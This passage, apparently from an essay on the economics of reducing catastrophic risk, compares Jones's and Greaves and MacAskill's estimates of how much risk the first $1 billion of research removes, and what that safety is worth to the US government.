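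The result also depends on how much risk the money removes, and Jones is far more pessimistic about this than Greaves and MacAskill. With annual American output at about $29 trillion, Jones's formula implies that the first $1 billion removes about 0.0012% of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume that it removes 1%, more than 800 times as much. If a government counts only the lives of its 340 million citizens, at $10 million each, the first $1 billion buys about $400 million worth of safety with Jones's 1% risk. With Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% risk, it buys $34 billion worth, because they assume it removes a much larger share of the risk. On the second estimate, a government could reasonably fund a few billion dollars of research and still refuse to spend a tenth of national output, since it would probably fund the most useful projects first.
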